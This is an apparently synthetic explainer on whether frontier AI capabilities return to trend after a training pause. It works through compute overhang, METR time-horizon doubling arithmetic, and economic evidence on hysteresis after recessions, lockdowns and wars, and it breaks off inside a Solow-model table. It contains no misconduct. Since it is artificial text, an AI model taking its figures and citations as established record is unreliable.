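# Would frontier AI capabilities return to trend after a training pause or stay permanently delayed?

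## What a training pause would interrupt, and what returning to trend means

A training pause is a period in which no one trains an AI model more capable than the best existing models. Developers might stop by choice, or because a law or international treaty requires it. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build nearly all of these models.

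After such a pause ended, capabilities might return to the path they would have followed without it, which forecasters call the trend. Or the delay might be permanent, with every later advance arriving late by the length of the pause. Economists ask the same question about a country's output after a recession or a war, and they have found cases of both. For AI, the answer depends largely on which inputs to better models would keep growing while frontier training was paused.

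### How frontier models improve

A large AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To train it, the developer's computers run the model on data, measure its errors, adjust the values slightly and repeat. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model mostly learns to predict text. Later stages reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Training compute is the total number of calculations used in training. Developers increase it by buying more or better chips and running them for longer, and models with more training compute have generally been more capable.

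Better methods are the other long-standing source of improvement. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less compute, and its effect multiplies that of the chips:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

If a developer uses ten times the compute of its last model, and methods have meanwhile become three times as efficient, the new model should match what the old methods would have achieved with thirty times the compute.

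AI systems now also do part of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which helps produce still more capable models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, studied this loop at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were growing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments keeps extra labour from speeding up research at all, but he thinks such a shortage could still limit the speedup later.

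Chips and money are outside inputs, which can grow whether or not frontier models improve. AI research labour is only partly an outside input. During a pause, developers could keep using the best existing model for research and run more copies of it as they got more chips, but they would not have a better model to replace it. A pause therefore interrupts both progress in frontier models and one of its causes, the improvement of AI research labour.

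### Four kinds of pause

Proposals for a pause differ in how much AI development they would stop, and so in what developers would have when the pause ended.

A training-only pause forbids only larger training runs, so researchers keep testing ideas on small models and factories keep producing chips. A research pause also stops all other work meant to raise capabilities, including small experiments, but chips continue to accumulate. A full freeze stops both capability research and the production of new AI chips. In a one-developer pause, a single company stops while its rivals continue.

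Existing models could still become more useful during a training-only pause. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) lists what could continue: modest further training of existing models, perhaps with a hundredth of the original compute per year; better harnesses (the software through which a model uses tools and works through long tasks); new company workflows; and more efficient data centres. Some of this work would improve what AI systems can do, so measured capabilities could rise even without a new frontier model. He also asks how much growth in capabilities and in the economy would still be lost per year of pause, and had found no good analysis of it.

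The exact wording of a ban matters for the same reason. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a 2023 debate over pauses, reports some agreement among the participants that governments would ban models above a compute threshold, such as the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Smaller models would stay legal, so algorithmic progress would keep improving the best model a developer could legally train, and given enough time a model below the threshold would surpass the old frontier. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in that debate, expected companies to exploit the loophole with models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

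A pause by one developer barely slows the frontier if rivals are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company that pauses may fall well behind its own earlier path while the world's best model improves on schedule. Any claim about recovery from such a pause has to specify whether it concerns the company or the frontier.

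### Delay, gap and the paths after a pause

Two measures describe how far a pause has set capabilities back. The delay is how many months behind the trend capabilities are in reaching a given level. The gap is how far capabilities are below the trend on a given date, usually expressed as a ratio. On a chart of capability over time, the delay is the horizontal distance between the trend and the actual curve, and the gap is the vertical distance.

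Delay has the advantage of not depending on the units of capability. Stretching or squeezing the vertical scale does not change the horizontal distance, whereas a capability gap of half on one benchmark may be a tenth on another.

The delay at the end of a pause can be shorter than the pause. *Pause For Thought* mentions a common objection to the six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023: most people thought companies needed more than six months of preliminary work before their next big training run anyway. A pause causes no delay if companies would have spent all of it preparing and are allowed to keep preparing.

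After the pause, capabilities could follow any of four paths:

- Immediate return to trend. Developers jump to the level they would have reached, and the delay vanishes within weeks. This takes an overhang, a stock of unused means of progress, such as chips or methods, that builds up during the pause and that developers can use at once when it ends.
- Gradual catch-up. Progress runs faster than the trend for a time, and the delay shrinks month by month.
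- Constant delay. The old pace resumes from the lower level, and every later advance comes late by the same number of months.
- Growing delay. Progress after the pause is slower than the trend, perhaps because research teams have dispersed or investors have left, and each advance comes later than the one before it.

Constant and growing delay are both forms of what economists call scarring, or hysteresis: a loss that remains after its cause has gone.

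The theoretical paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives gradual catch-up from compute growth alone. In its model, a lab pauses at one level of capability while its compute keeps growing. The next milestone is delayed by the full length of the pause, but the added compute lets the lab reach each later milestone faster than it otherwise would have, so the delay shrinks. If compute is fixed, the lab follows its original path with a constant delay. The result assumes that the additional compute is available and useful on the first day after the pause, which is more plausible for a training-only pause than for a full freeze.

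The literature also uses "catch-up" to mean a follower drawing level with the leading developer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, models a follower six months behind the leader. Over a 24-month pause that both sides respect, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7, as methods spread from the leader to the follower (diffusion). Followers can catch up while the frontier stands still, so a shorter catch-up time in this sense is not evidence that the frontier has returned to its trend.

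### A worked example with time horizons

METR's time horizon gives these definitions numbers. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, two statisticians at Berkeley, set out the procedure. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks against the clock. Each AI system attempts the same tasks, usually several times over. METR's original method then fits a curve for each system:

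log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, α is the system's ability, and β is how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, so log₂ t = α/β. For GPT-4 it is about four minutes.

In November 2026 METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Suppose the best model's horizon is a round 24 hours when a six-month pause begins and stays there until the pause ends. Six months is 6/3.6, or 1.67, doublings, so on trend the horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^1.67, about 3.2, to 76 hours. The actual horizon would be 31% of that.

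If training resumes at the old pace after the six-month pause, the delay stays at six months indefinitely. To catch up within a year, developers must make 18 months of trend progress in 12 months. At the trend's doubling time of 3.6 months, that is five doublings, so the doubling time must fall to 2.4 months. If the trend doubles every d months and actual progress doubles every d′ months, the delay shrinks by d/d′ − 1 months per month. With d at 3.6, the delay shrinks by half a month per month if d′ is 2.4, and grows by a fifth of a month per month if d′ is 4.5.

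| Path after a six-month pause | Doubling time after the pause | Horizon 6 months after the end | Horizon 12 months after the end | Delay at 12 months | Share of trend at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate return | a jump, then 3.6 months | 242 hours | 768 hours | none | 100% |
| Gradual catch-up | 2.4 months | 136 hours | 768 hours | none | 100% |
| Constant delay | 3.6 months | 76 hours | 242 hours | 6 months | 31% |
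| Growing delay | 4.5 months | 60 hours | 152 hours | 8.4 months | 20% |

With a constant delay, the horizon is 52 hours short of the trend on the day the pause ends and 526 hours short a year later. The gap in hours grows tenfold even though the delay in months stays the same. The ratio of the horizon to the trend also stays the same, but only because the doubling time in this example is fixed.

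If the trend accelerates, a system that stays the same number of months behind it will have a shrinking share of the trend's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019. At that rate, a system six months behind the trend has 55% of the trend's horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it has 31%. Conversely, a developer that stayed at 55% while the doubling time shortened from seven months to 3.6 would see its delay fall from six months to about three. Its share of the trend's horizon would be no higher, and its gap in hours would have grown.

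### The overhang argument of 2023

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. Thousands of people signed it. That September, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on the idea among forecasters and activists who mostly agreed that AI was dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, the organisers could find no one to defend the letter's simple six-month pause, and one of the main reasons was the compute overhang.

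The argument starts from two long-standing sources of progress, algorithms and hardware. A pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models on which to test new methods. It would not slow hardware at all, so chips would keep getting faster and cheaper. When the pause ended, all the companies would rush to build models that used six months of accumulated improvement. Progress would then come in one jump instead of small steps, which would make matters worse because small steps let developers find and fix problems in relatively simple systems. Matthew Barnett extended the argument to longer pauses. He argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release a disastrous overhang or need ever more international pressure to hold.

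This forecast is the first row of the table, an immediate return to trend. It requires hardware to keep growing and algorithmic progress to continue almost undisturbed during the pause. The second condition is credible in a training-only pause but false by definition in a research pause. Suppose compute and algorithms each supply half of the trend's doublings. After a six-month research pause, developers would have six months of new chips but no new methods. The overhang would make up three of the six months, and the other three would remain as delay unless research afterwards ran faster than before. Developers must also be able to use the new chips quickly. If a big training run takes more than six months of preparation and the pause halts that work too, any jump would come months after the pause ends.

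Supporters of a pause had other ways of ending it in mind. David Manheim wanted an agency to license frontier models once the pause was over, so that the accumulated compute would come into use gradually. Belrose doubted that governments could manage this, because political pressure to lift the pause would grow as countries outside it caught up. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, examined which technical conditions make a pause more or less useful.

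The argument is still made. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left idle under an international agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ended. The paper adds a condition that the 2023 version of the argument left implicit. Faster catch-up adds risk by itself only if danger rises more steeply than the speed of progress. If danger rises in proportion to speed, the total risk stays the same, because developers pass through each dangerous stage in correspondingly less time.

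The question has become practical in 2026 because leading developers have begun to delay training. OpenAI paused frontier training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing frontier AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). How much time such tools could gain depends on whether capabilities return to trend after a pause.

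### Why the trend is uncertain

Once a pause begins, forecasters have to estimate the no-pause trend from earlier data, and the estimate depends heavily on which data they use. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that METR's time horizons doubled about every 210 days over the whole record, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

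The same progress after a pause can be behind, on or ahead of trend, depending on which trend it is compared with. If horizons double every three months for a year after a six-month pause, they will have doubled four times in 18 months. A trend of one doubling every 3.6 months would have produced five doublings, so capabilities would be at half the expected level and 3.6 months behind. They would be within about a week of the 2025 trend, which doubles every 135 days, and about ten months ahead of a trend that doubles every seven months.

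A forecast from a period without any pause shows how easily this could happen. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that less than two months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after one with a horizon of five hours. By then Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative. If a short pause had come just before the release of Opus 4.6, the new model would have looked like strong evidence of catch-up.

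The recent acceleration can also be read in more than one way. If METR's interval for Anthropic is right, six months of trend progress in late 2026 equal 8 to 18 months at the earlier rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old slope, also fit the data quite well. Because the jump would not repeat, this reading gives a lower trend for the months ahead than a sustained doubling of the pace would, and capabilities would need to reach a lower level to count as recovered.

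Measurement error could hide a delay of several months. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because its tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress, so a six-month delay would fall within the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which suggests that the slope of the trend is reliable. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong, which is equivalent to a little over four months of trend. Such an error would not distort comparisons between models if it affected them all equally. But if METR replaced its tasks during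 a pause, a change in how the new tasks were timed could be mistaken for several months of delay or catch-up.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they show that the same proportional increase is harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A gap of one third therefore represents a larger difference in capability at some horizons than at others.

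The trend also varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have focused much of their training. It cautions that other skills may not have sped up as much. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's measure give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded on its own research work. OpenAI's recorded horizons also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Some of that difference must come from the tasks, since work inside a company is vaguer than a benchmark and some of it may be impossible to complete. But after a pause, capabilities could return to trend on programming tests and still be months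 behind in ordinary research.

This can lead to two opposite mistakes. If progress was already speeding up when the pause began, fast growth afterwards may be acceleration that would have happened anyway, and observers who compare it with the older, slower trend will mistake it for catch-up. If progress was about to slow for an unrelated reason, such as a chip shortage, the shortfall afterwards will look like scarring. Forecasters can limit both errors by choosing the trends, tests and margin of error before a pause ends, and by reporting the delay under several trends. If only one developer pauses, the others' progress offers a partial check on what the trend would have been, though a poor one if they gained customers or researchers from the company that paused.

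## Permanent output loss after recessions and financial crises

Economists who study recessions also have to compare actual output with an estimate of what it would have been without the interruption. They usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. For four decades they have disagreed about whether GDP returns to its earlier trend after a fall. Their evidence covers hundreds of crises, far more than the number of interruptions in the history of AI.

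### Two statistical pictures of output

In the older picture, output grows along a fixed trend, and recessions are temporary departures from it. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary. In the rival picture, each shock moves the trend itself, and growth resumes from wherever output has landed. A series that behaves this way has a unit root. One equation covers both cases:

shortfall this year = ρ × shortfall last year + new shocks

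Here ρ is the share of a shortfall that remains from one year to the next. With no further shocks, a 10% loss becomes 10 × ρ^k percent after k years, so it fades if ρ is below one and is permanent if ρ is exactly one.

| Share surviving each year (ρ) | Loss after 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25% | 0.01% | none to speak of |
| 0.9 | 7.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
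| 1 (unit root) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If half of the 10% shortfall persists from each year to the next, 1.25% remains after three years. If all of it persists, the country is permanently 10% poorer than it would have been, even though it grows as fast as before. The dispute has lasted so long because a loss that fades as slowly as the one in the 0.95 row is hard to distinguish over a decade from one that never fades, especially when new shocks keep arriving.

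In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long American data series and could not reject a unit root in any of them except unemployment. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review of the field by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023), explains that this result threatened the standard view of recessions as temporary dips in demand. The result was weaker than it looked, because the tests had little power to detect a slow return to trend. Later statisticians got different answers from the same data by changing the number of past years in the equation or their starting assumptions about ρ. In one reanalysis, 7 of the 14 series had a unit root under one set of assumptions, while 11 looked stationary under another.

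The evidence that shocks to output persist is clearer in other countries than in the United States. John Cochrane measured how much of the yearly variation in American output persists over long periods, on a scale where one means that output is a pure random walk and zero means that every shock fades. His estimate was about a third. Timothy Cogley applied the method to nine rich countries over 1871–1985 and found an average of 1.16. American output seems to have had an unusually strong tendency to return to its trend.

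A unit root corresponds to the constant delay described earlier, and a trend-stationary series to catch-up. Economists report the gap in output, and the same percentage gap can mean very different delays depending on the growth rate. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, a lasting loss of 10% is a delay of a little over five years. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 10% shortfall is a delay of a little over two weeks. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of the loss after an AI pause from the size of a typical loss after a recession. The useful evidence is whether losses after recessions fade, and why.

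### How large the lasting losses are

The United States had few recessions between the Great Depression and 2008, and most of them were shallow. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) avoided this limitation by using data from 190 countries, many of which had suffered much larger shocks. It modelled a country's growth each year as depending on its growth in previous years and on whether a crisis had struck. Comparing the model's projections with and without a crisis gives the estimated effect on output in each year. Output would return to its old path only if growth later exceeded its normal rate by as much in total as it had fallen short.

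On average, output did not return to its earlier trend after a crisis. It stayed about 5% lower after a balance of payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign money and its currency often collapses. The lasting loss was about 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when both happened together. Some political crises also left lasting losses, but output partly rebounded after civil wars.

Critics soon questioned the method. Adam Elbourne and Bert Smid found that slight changes to the equation substantially altered the estimated effect of a banking crisis. Xiaoming Cai and Wouter den Haan pointed out that the equation makes every shock equally persistent. GDP is close to a random walk, so at least some of its shocks are permanent, and a model with only one kind of shock will therefore show crises as permanent too.

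Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, designed a test that avoids both problems. They compared output several years after a crisis with what a country's earlier output would have predicted, without first estimating how shocks of all kinds fade. In one of their constructed examples, the effect of a crisis disappears within a year, but the standard equation would show it fading by little more than a third a year. But with real data from 99 countries for 1974–2001, they reached much the same answer as Cerra and Saxena. An average banking crisis cut output by up to 10% after five years, with little sign of recovery afterwards. The loss was 14% in Africa and 6% elsewhere.

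Larger shocks leave larger losses. *Recovery from Economic Disasters* (Ćorić and Škrabić Perić, 2020) examined 180 extreme falls in output in 38 countries over two centuries, and 204 in 182 countries since the Second World War. The average loss rose above 26% in the first few years and was very persistent.

Regaining the old level of output is a much weaker test of recovery than returning to trend. *Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014) found that after 100 banking crises, countries took about eight years on average to regain their previous peak in income per person. A country that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year is still about 15% below trend at that point. Headlines about economic recovery usually refer to the peak. Likewise, a new AI model that beat the last one trained before a pause would not show that capabilities had returned to trend.

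Some of these averages depend heavily on a few countries. According to a World Economic Forum article (2015), Christina and David Romer found that output fell by about 3 to 4% after a moderate financial crisis. The slow recovery in their average was due entirely to Japan's "lost decade". Outcomes varied widely after the very large crises of the 1990s in Japan and Scandinavia. Lasting losses are common after financial crises, but a forecaster cannot infer their size from the severity of the crisis.

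The loss may keep growing. Laurence Ball compared official estimates of potential output, or what an economy could produce, in 23 economies with the path those estimates had followed in 2007. The average loss after the global financial crisis was 8.4%, and in the hardest-hit countries potential output was also growing more slowly than before. Cerra and colleagues cite a study of 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies in which about 70% left a persistent gap. Some were also followed by slower growth, a pattern called super-hysteresis, which corresponds to the growing delay described above for AI.

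### How a temporary slump leaves a permanent mark

A slump can reduce later output by cancelling investment, damaging workers' prospects, or slowing research and the spread of new technology. Whether the loss is permanent depends on what happens to each of these once spending returns.

Lower investment is the simplest way a recession can reduce later output. Firms that expect fewer sales postpone new factories and machines, so the country has less capital and produces less when demand returns. In the standard theory of growth, this loss is temporary. Capital has diminishing returns, so an extra machine earns more where machines are scarce. The higher return attracts investment until the country is back on its old path.

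The correction fails if returns do not diminish. In one influential model, new capital also creates knowledge that other firms pick up, so that output is simply proportional to the capital stock:

Y = AK

A country with 10% less capital (K) then has 10% less output (Y), but the return on each new machine is unchanged, so investors have no added reason to invest. The country grows at its old rate from a lower level and never closes the gap.

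Investment stayed low after 2008. *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis* (Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar, 2019) identifies this as a key reason the output losses persisted. Countries had less capital and lower productivity than their earlier trends implied, whether or not they had a banking crisis.

Economists in this field first used the word hysteresis to describe lasting effects on employment. In Britain, unemployment never exceeded 3.3% between 1945 and 1970, but by 1986 it was over 12% and few forecasters expected it to fall much. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) asked why the effects of the 1970s shocks had lasted so long. They considered lost skills as an explanation, but preferred the idea that wages are set to protect the people who still have jobs. When a recession puts some people out of work, they argued,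 the smaller group still employed can bargain for higher pay without regard for those outside, which leaves employers no reason to rehire the others.

Later research has found more direct evidence of damage to the unemployed. Their skills erode, their knowledge of their old firm becomes useless, and new employers see a long gap in work as a bad sign. People who graduate during a recession earn less for years. Danny Yagan compared American localities after the 2007–09 recession and found that each extra percentage point of unemployment during the recession persistently lowered local employment by over 0.3 percentage points.

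This damage is long-lasting for a country but probably not permanent. Blanchard and Summers used "hysteresis" loosely, for any case in which ρ is close to one. They estimated ρ over the previous century at 0.93 in Britain and 0.90 in the United States, which means that half of a rise in unemployment would fade in roughly ten years in Britain and seven in the United States. European unemployment eventually came down. Scarred workers also retire, and new ones without the same history replace them.

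Research can leave a more durable loss, because each advance builds on the last. Growth models often describe the stock of technology, Z, with an equation of this form:

Z next year = Z this year × g(J)

J is the amount of research done during the year, and g(J) is the growth it produces. Suppose normal research raises the level of technology, Z, by 2% a year, and a two-year slump halves that growth. At the end of the slump, Z is about 2% below its old path. When research returns to normal, Z grows by 2% a year again, but the shortfall stays at about 2%. Only a period of above-normal research can remove it. Cerra and colleagues warn that governments may find it hard to bring about such a period.

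Companies cut research spending when sales fall, and those with weak finances cut it most. This happens even though a recession could in principle help research by making idle workers and equipment available for it.

New technology also has to reach the firms that can use it. In *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) found that adoption sped up in booms and slowed in slumps, even after adjusting for new technologies spreading fastest in their early years. Their data covered 26 production technologies, from synthetic fabrics to CT scanners, that spread through British and American industry between 1947 and 2003. For three internet technologies in Britain, including broadband, the speed of adoption fell by 75% in the downturn of 2008–09 and later settled about 10% below its average.

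Anzoategui and colleagues then built these two stages, research and adoption, into a model of the American economy. Slower adoption explained much of the fall in productivity during and after the 2008 crisis, and less efficient research explained most of the slowdown before it. Technologies that firms failed to adopt still exist, so firms can take them up quickly when conditions improve. This backlog is a kind of overhang, and it doesn't build up if the research never happened.

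Recent studies disagree about which of these channels matters most. Hakamada, Lama and Medina (2025) link the failure of output to return to its earlier trend after 2008 to lower investment, slower technology adoption and weaker productivity. But Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, found that falls in demand with permanent effects reduced employment and investment while leaving output per worker largely unchanged. Long-term unemployment rose, people left the labour force, and the least productive workers suffered most. If that is the usual pattern, the lasting damage is mainly to employment, and the evidence that slumps do lasting harm to technology is weaker than it first appears.

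### The plucking model

In 1964, Milton Friedman compared output to something different, an elastic string stretched along the underside of a board. The string is plucked downwards at random points and springs back each time. The board represents the most an economy can produce, and the plucks represent recessions. A deeper pluck brings a larger rebound, but the size of a rebound is unrelated to the next pluck.

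*A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2019) tested this using US unemployment data from January 1948 to February 2020. Each additional percentage point that unemployment rose in a recession was followed by an additional 1.12-point fall in the next expansion. The size of the rise accounted for 59% of the variation in the size of the fall. A long or strong expansion did not significantly predict a worse recession. Unemployment also rose about twice as fast as it fell, at 1.9 points a year compared with 0.9.

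Their explanation is that employers rarely cut wages. Extra demand for workers in good times mostly raises pay, but in bad times pay cannot fall far enough, so firms lay people off. Unemployment therefore rises far above its resting point but seldom drops far below it.

The pattern is strong, but the sample is small, with only ten recessions in one country. A bigger problem is that the test uses unemployment, the only one of 14 series for which Nelson and Plosser could reject a unit root. Unemployment can return to normal while output stays below its earlier trend. After the 2008 crisis, American unemployment eventually reached low levels, but the share of the population in work was still clearly below its earlier trend because many people had stopped looking for jobs. An economy with full employment can also lack the capital and technology it would have acquired without the slump.

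Friedman's plucking model has some support in output data too. One study that allowed for a bounce after recessions found that American GDP recovered most of its losses, but that the bounce in other countries was very small. The model seems to describe the recovery of idle workers and machines well, particularly in the United States. It is less informative about investments and inventions that a recession prevented.

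### Were the old trends ever attainable?

Measuring a loss against the path before a crisis may overstate it, because financial crises often follow booms in credit and house prices, when people spend more than they can sustain. Suppose a country's output was 4% above its sustainable level just before a crisis. If output later settles 10% below the extended pre-crisis trend, the crisis is responsible for about six points, and the other four could not have been sustained anyway. This objection has some force against Cerra and Saxena's own estimates, since they found strong evidence of excessive optimism about growth before financial crises.

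The trend may also have been slowing for unrelated reasons. John Fernald and colleagues showed that American productivity growth had weakened by about 2004 or 2005, well before the crisis. Another study attributes part of the slow recovery in jobs after recent American recessions to women's employment, which had been catching up with men's since the 1970s and could not keep rising as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier trends would have blamed the recession for both the weaker productivity growth and the slow recovery in jobs.

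Defenders of hysteresis reply that a pre-existing slowdown does not explain why countries with larger crises suffered larger lasting losses. They have also looked at slumps that did not follow a boom. A country that fixes its exchange rate and lets money move freely across its borders has to follow foreign interest rates, whatever its own economy is doing. Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor used such cases in a study of 17 countries over 125 years. They found that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates reduced output by 6% over 12 years in the full sample, and by about 2.5% since the Second World War. Countries that cut public spending or raised taxes more sharply after 2008 also had larger persistent losses.

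The studies of interest rates are better evidence because they don't require guessing how inflated the earlier trend was. They suggest that some temporary shocks leave lasting losses. But the drop from 6% to 2.5% between the samples is large, and the measured loss after any single financial crisis probably includes some growth that would not have happened even without the crisis.

Policy also affects whether output recovers. After the deep American recession of 1981–82, output rebounded quickly with no visible effect on productivity. Anzoategui and colleagues attribute this largely to aggressive government spending and interest rate cuts. In 2008, interest rates soon fell close to zero, leaving little room for further cuts, while households were paying off debt. The slump lasted long enough for cuts in research and technology adoption to accumulate.

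### The lockdowns of 2020

The Covid-19 lockdowns are the closest economic precedent for a deliberate pause. In spring 2020, governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of the virus. Factories remained intact, workers mostly kept their skills, and most firms survived, many with public support.

American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, and was back at 3.5% in July 2022, 27 months later. In the expansions that Dupraz and colleagues studied, unemployment fell by an average of 0.9 points a year. At that pace, the recovery would have taken more than 12 years. One reason for the faster recovery is that more than three quarters of the unemployed in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and expected to return to the same employer, which avoided the time needed to find new jobs and train replacements.

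US output also recovered, and by 2024 it had passed its old trend. In January 2020 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, expected growth of 2.2% that year and an average of 1.7% a year over the following decade. That would have put output in 2024 about 9% above its 2019 level. According to the official national accounts, it was about 12% above.

The euro area did less well. In December 2019 the European Central Bank projected growth of 1.1% in 2020 and 1.4% in each of the next two years. By 2022 output was less than 1% below that path. If growth had continued at 1.4%, output in 2024 would have been about 7% above its 2019 level, but it was about 5% above.

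The lockdowns probably did not cause most of the European shortfall, because output had nearly returned to the projected path by 2022 and fell behind it again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. In the United States, large government spending and high immigration, rather than the lockdowns, raised output above the January 2020 forecast, which may also have been too low to begin with. Still, if suspending a large part of the economy always left a permanent loss of similar size, one of these two comparisons should show it clearly, and neither does.

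### From lost output to lost capabilities

A training pause resembles a lockdown in that both deliberately stop an activity while leaving the equipment and skills in place. But GDP measures what a country produces in one year, while the capability of the best AI model is the result of all the advances so far. A country's output recovers once activity returns to normal, since a reopened restaurant can serve its usual number of dinners without first cooking the ones it missed. A developer that resumes training at its normal pace is still behind trend until it makes the advances it missed.

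Capability is therefore more like Z, the stock of technology, than like GDP, and a return to the normal rate of research does not remove the shortfall. To remove it, developers need either more inputs than they had before the pause or an overhang, and both depend on what continued during the pause.

A training-only pause resembles a slump in which firms keep investing and inventing but postpone adoption. The resulting backlog can make recovery fast. A research pause is closer to a slump in which firms stop inventing, which leaves no backlog of methods. A full freeze also cancels investment, and the resulting shortfall in chips lasts until manufacturers build more than they would have without the freeze.

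The evidence on employment applies poorly to an AI pause. It concerns long-term unemployment among the least productive workers, whereas AI researchers can find other work easily and would mostly keep doing research during a training-only pause. The studies of research and adoption are more relevant, but they concern partial cuts over several years, and economists still dispute how much of the later loss those cuts caused.

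A short pause could also become a long slump in investment if companies doubted that the pause would end on time and cancelled chip orders. If nothing then drew in extra investment, the Y = AK model implies that developers' stock of chips would grow at its old rate from a smaller base, so each later advance would still come late.

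## Catch-up growth after wars and natural disasters

Wars provide the best-known evidence that economies can return to trend. Much of urban Japan and Germany lay in ruins in 1945, and within a generation both countries were among the world's largest economies. The standard explanation is diminishing returns to capital, described above. The economist Robert Solow's 1956 model expresses this mathematically and predicts how long a full recovery should take.

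### The Solow model

In the model, output (Y) depends on capital (K), the number of workers (L) and the level of technology (A), which multiplies what each worker can do:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

The exponent α is capital's share of national income, usually about a third, so 1% more capital raises output by about a third of a percent. People save a fixed share s of output, and all savings become new capital. The workforce grows at rate n and technology at rate g, and a share d of the capital wears out each year.

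Capital therefore grows at a rate of sY/K − d. On its long-run path it grows at n + g, just fast enough to equip a larger and more productive workforce, so on that path sY/K equals n + g + d. Now suppose a war reduces capital to a fraction x of its path but leaves workers and technology unharmed. Output falls by less than capital does, so Y/K rises to x^(α − 1) times its usual value. Savings are then larger relative to the capital that remains, and capital grows faster than its path by this amount each year:

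(n + g + d) × (x^(α − 1) − 1)

When capital grows faster than its trend, output grows faster than its own trend by α times as much. For small losses, the shortfall closes at a rate of about (1 − α)(n + g + d) a year. If α were one, as in the Y = AK model, that rate would be zero.

Take a war that destroys half the capital in a country where α is one third and n + g + d is 8%, made up of 1% population growth, 2% technical progress and 5% depreciation. Output falls by about 21%, and an extra machine now earns 59% more than before. The approximate rule gives a closing rate of 5.3% a year. Growth at first runs 1.2 points above trend, and half of the shortfall disappears in 13 years. The approximation is slightly too slow for such a large loss. Solving the model exactly gives 1.6 points and 12 years, as in this table:

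| Years after the war | Output as a share of trend | Growth above trend | Approximate delay in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 1.6 points | 12 years |
| 5 | 85% | 1.1 points | 8 years |
| 10 | 88% | 0.7 points | 6 years |
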